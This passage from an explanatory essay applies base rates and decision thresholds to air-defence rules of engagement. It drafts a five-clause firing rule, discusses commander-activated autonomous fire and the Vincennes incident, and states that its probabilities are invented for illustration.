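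Base rates affect the decision even more than the harms do. If the object were beside the air route, it would have only a 15% chance of being hostile even after the camera image matched the radar reading, which is below all three thresholds. Another radar reading would not help much, so the crew would need much stronger evidence, such as a close view showing a warhead and no cockpit.

A written rule for all three situations could read:

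1. **Ordinary defence:** Hold fire, broadcast a warning and point a camera at the object. Fire if the camera identifies an attack drone. If time runs out first, hold fire and order people to take cover.
2. **Missile attack:** Fire unless a transponder reply, flight plan or camera image indicates a friendly or civilian aircraft.
3. **Civilian air route:** Hold fire, call air traffic control and send an aircraft to look. Fire only after a clear visual identification of an attack drone, or if the object attacks.
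4. **Faulty equipment:** If the transponder system has failed its latest check, ignore the lack of a reply.
5. **Changing rules:** Only the harbour commander may declare a missile attack. The declaration lapses after ten minutes unless the commander renews it.

Clause 4 matters most on an ordinary day. Without the evidence from silence, the chance that the object is hostile falls from 69% to 31%. A camera identification then raises it only to 80%, which just reaches the threshold. During the missile attack, the chance is still 97%, so the crew should fire.

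Clause 2 could also govern an autonomous weapon. The commander would judge the situation once, then activate automatic fire for up to ten minutes, which fits Work's principles. The ICRC's proposed limit would not rule this out, because incoming missiles and attack drones are military by nature. The same setting would be indefensible beside the air route, because about 49 of every 50 objects the weapon fired at on this evidence would be harmless.

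Much of the risk therefore comes from Clause 5. If the commander declares an attack too late, drones get through while crews wait for a camera. If a frightened crew could declare an attack because of a single doubtful object, the rule would lower the required certainty just when the crew was most likely to misread that object, as the crew of the Vincennes did during a gun battle. The declaration should rest on separate evidence, such as detected launches or explosions in the port.

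The figures are invented, and a navy would have to estimate its own from routine logs. It could then test the rule in a simulator by showing crews the same object in all three situations, with and without a transponder fault. It would count the harmless aircraft they shoot down and the drones they let through.
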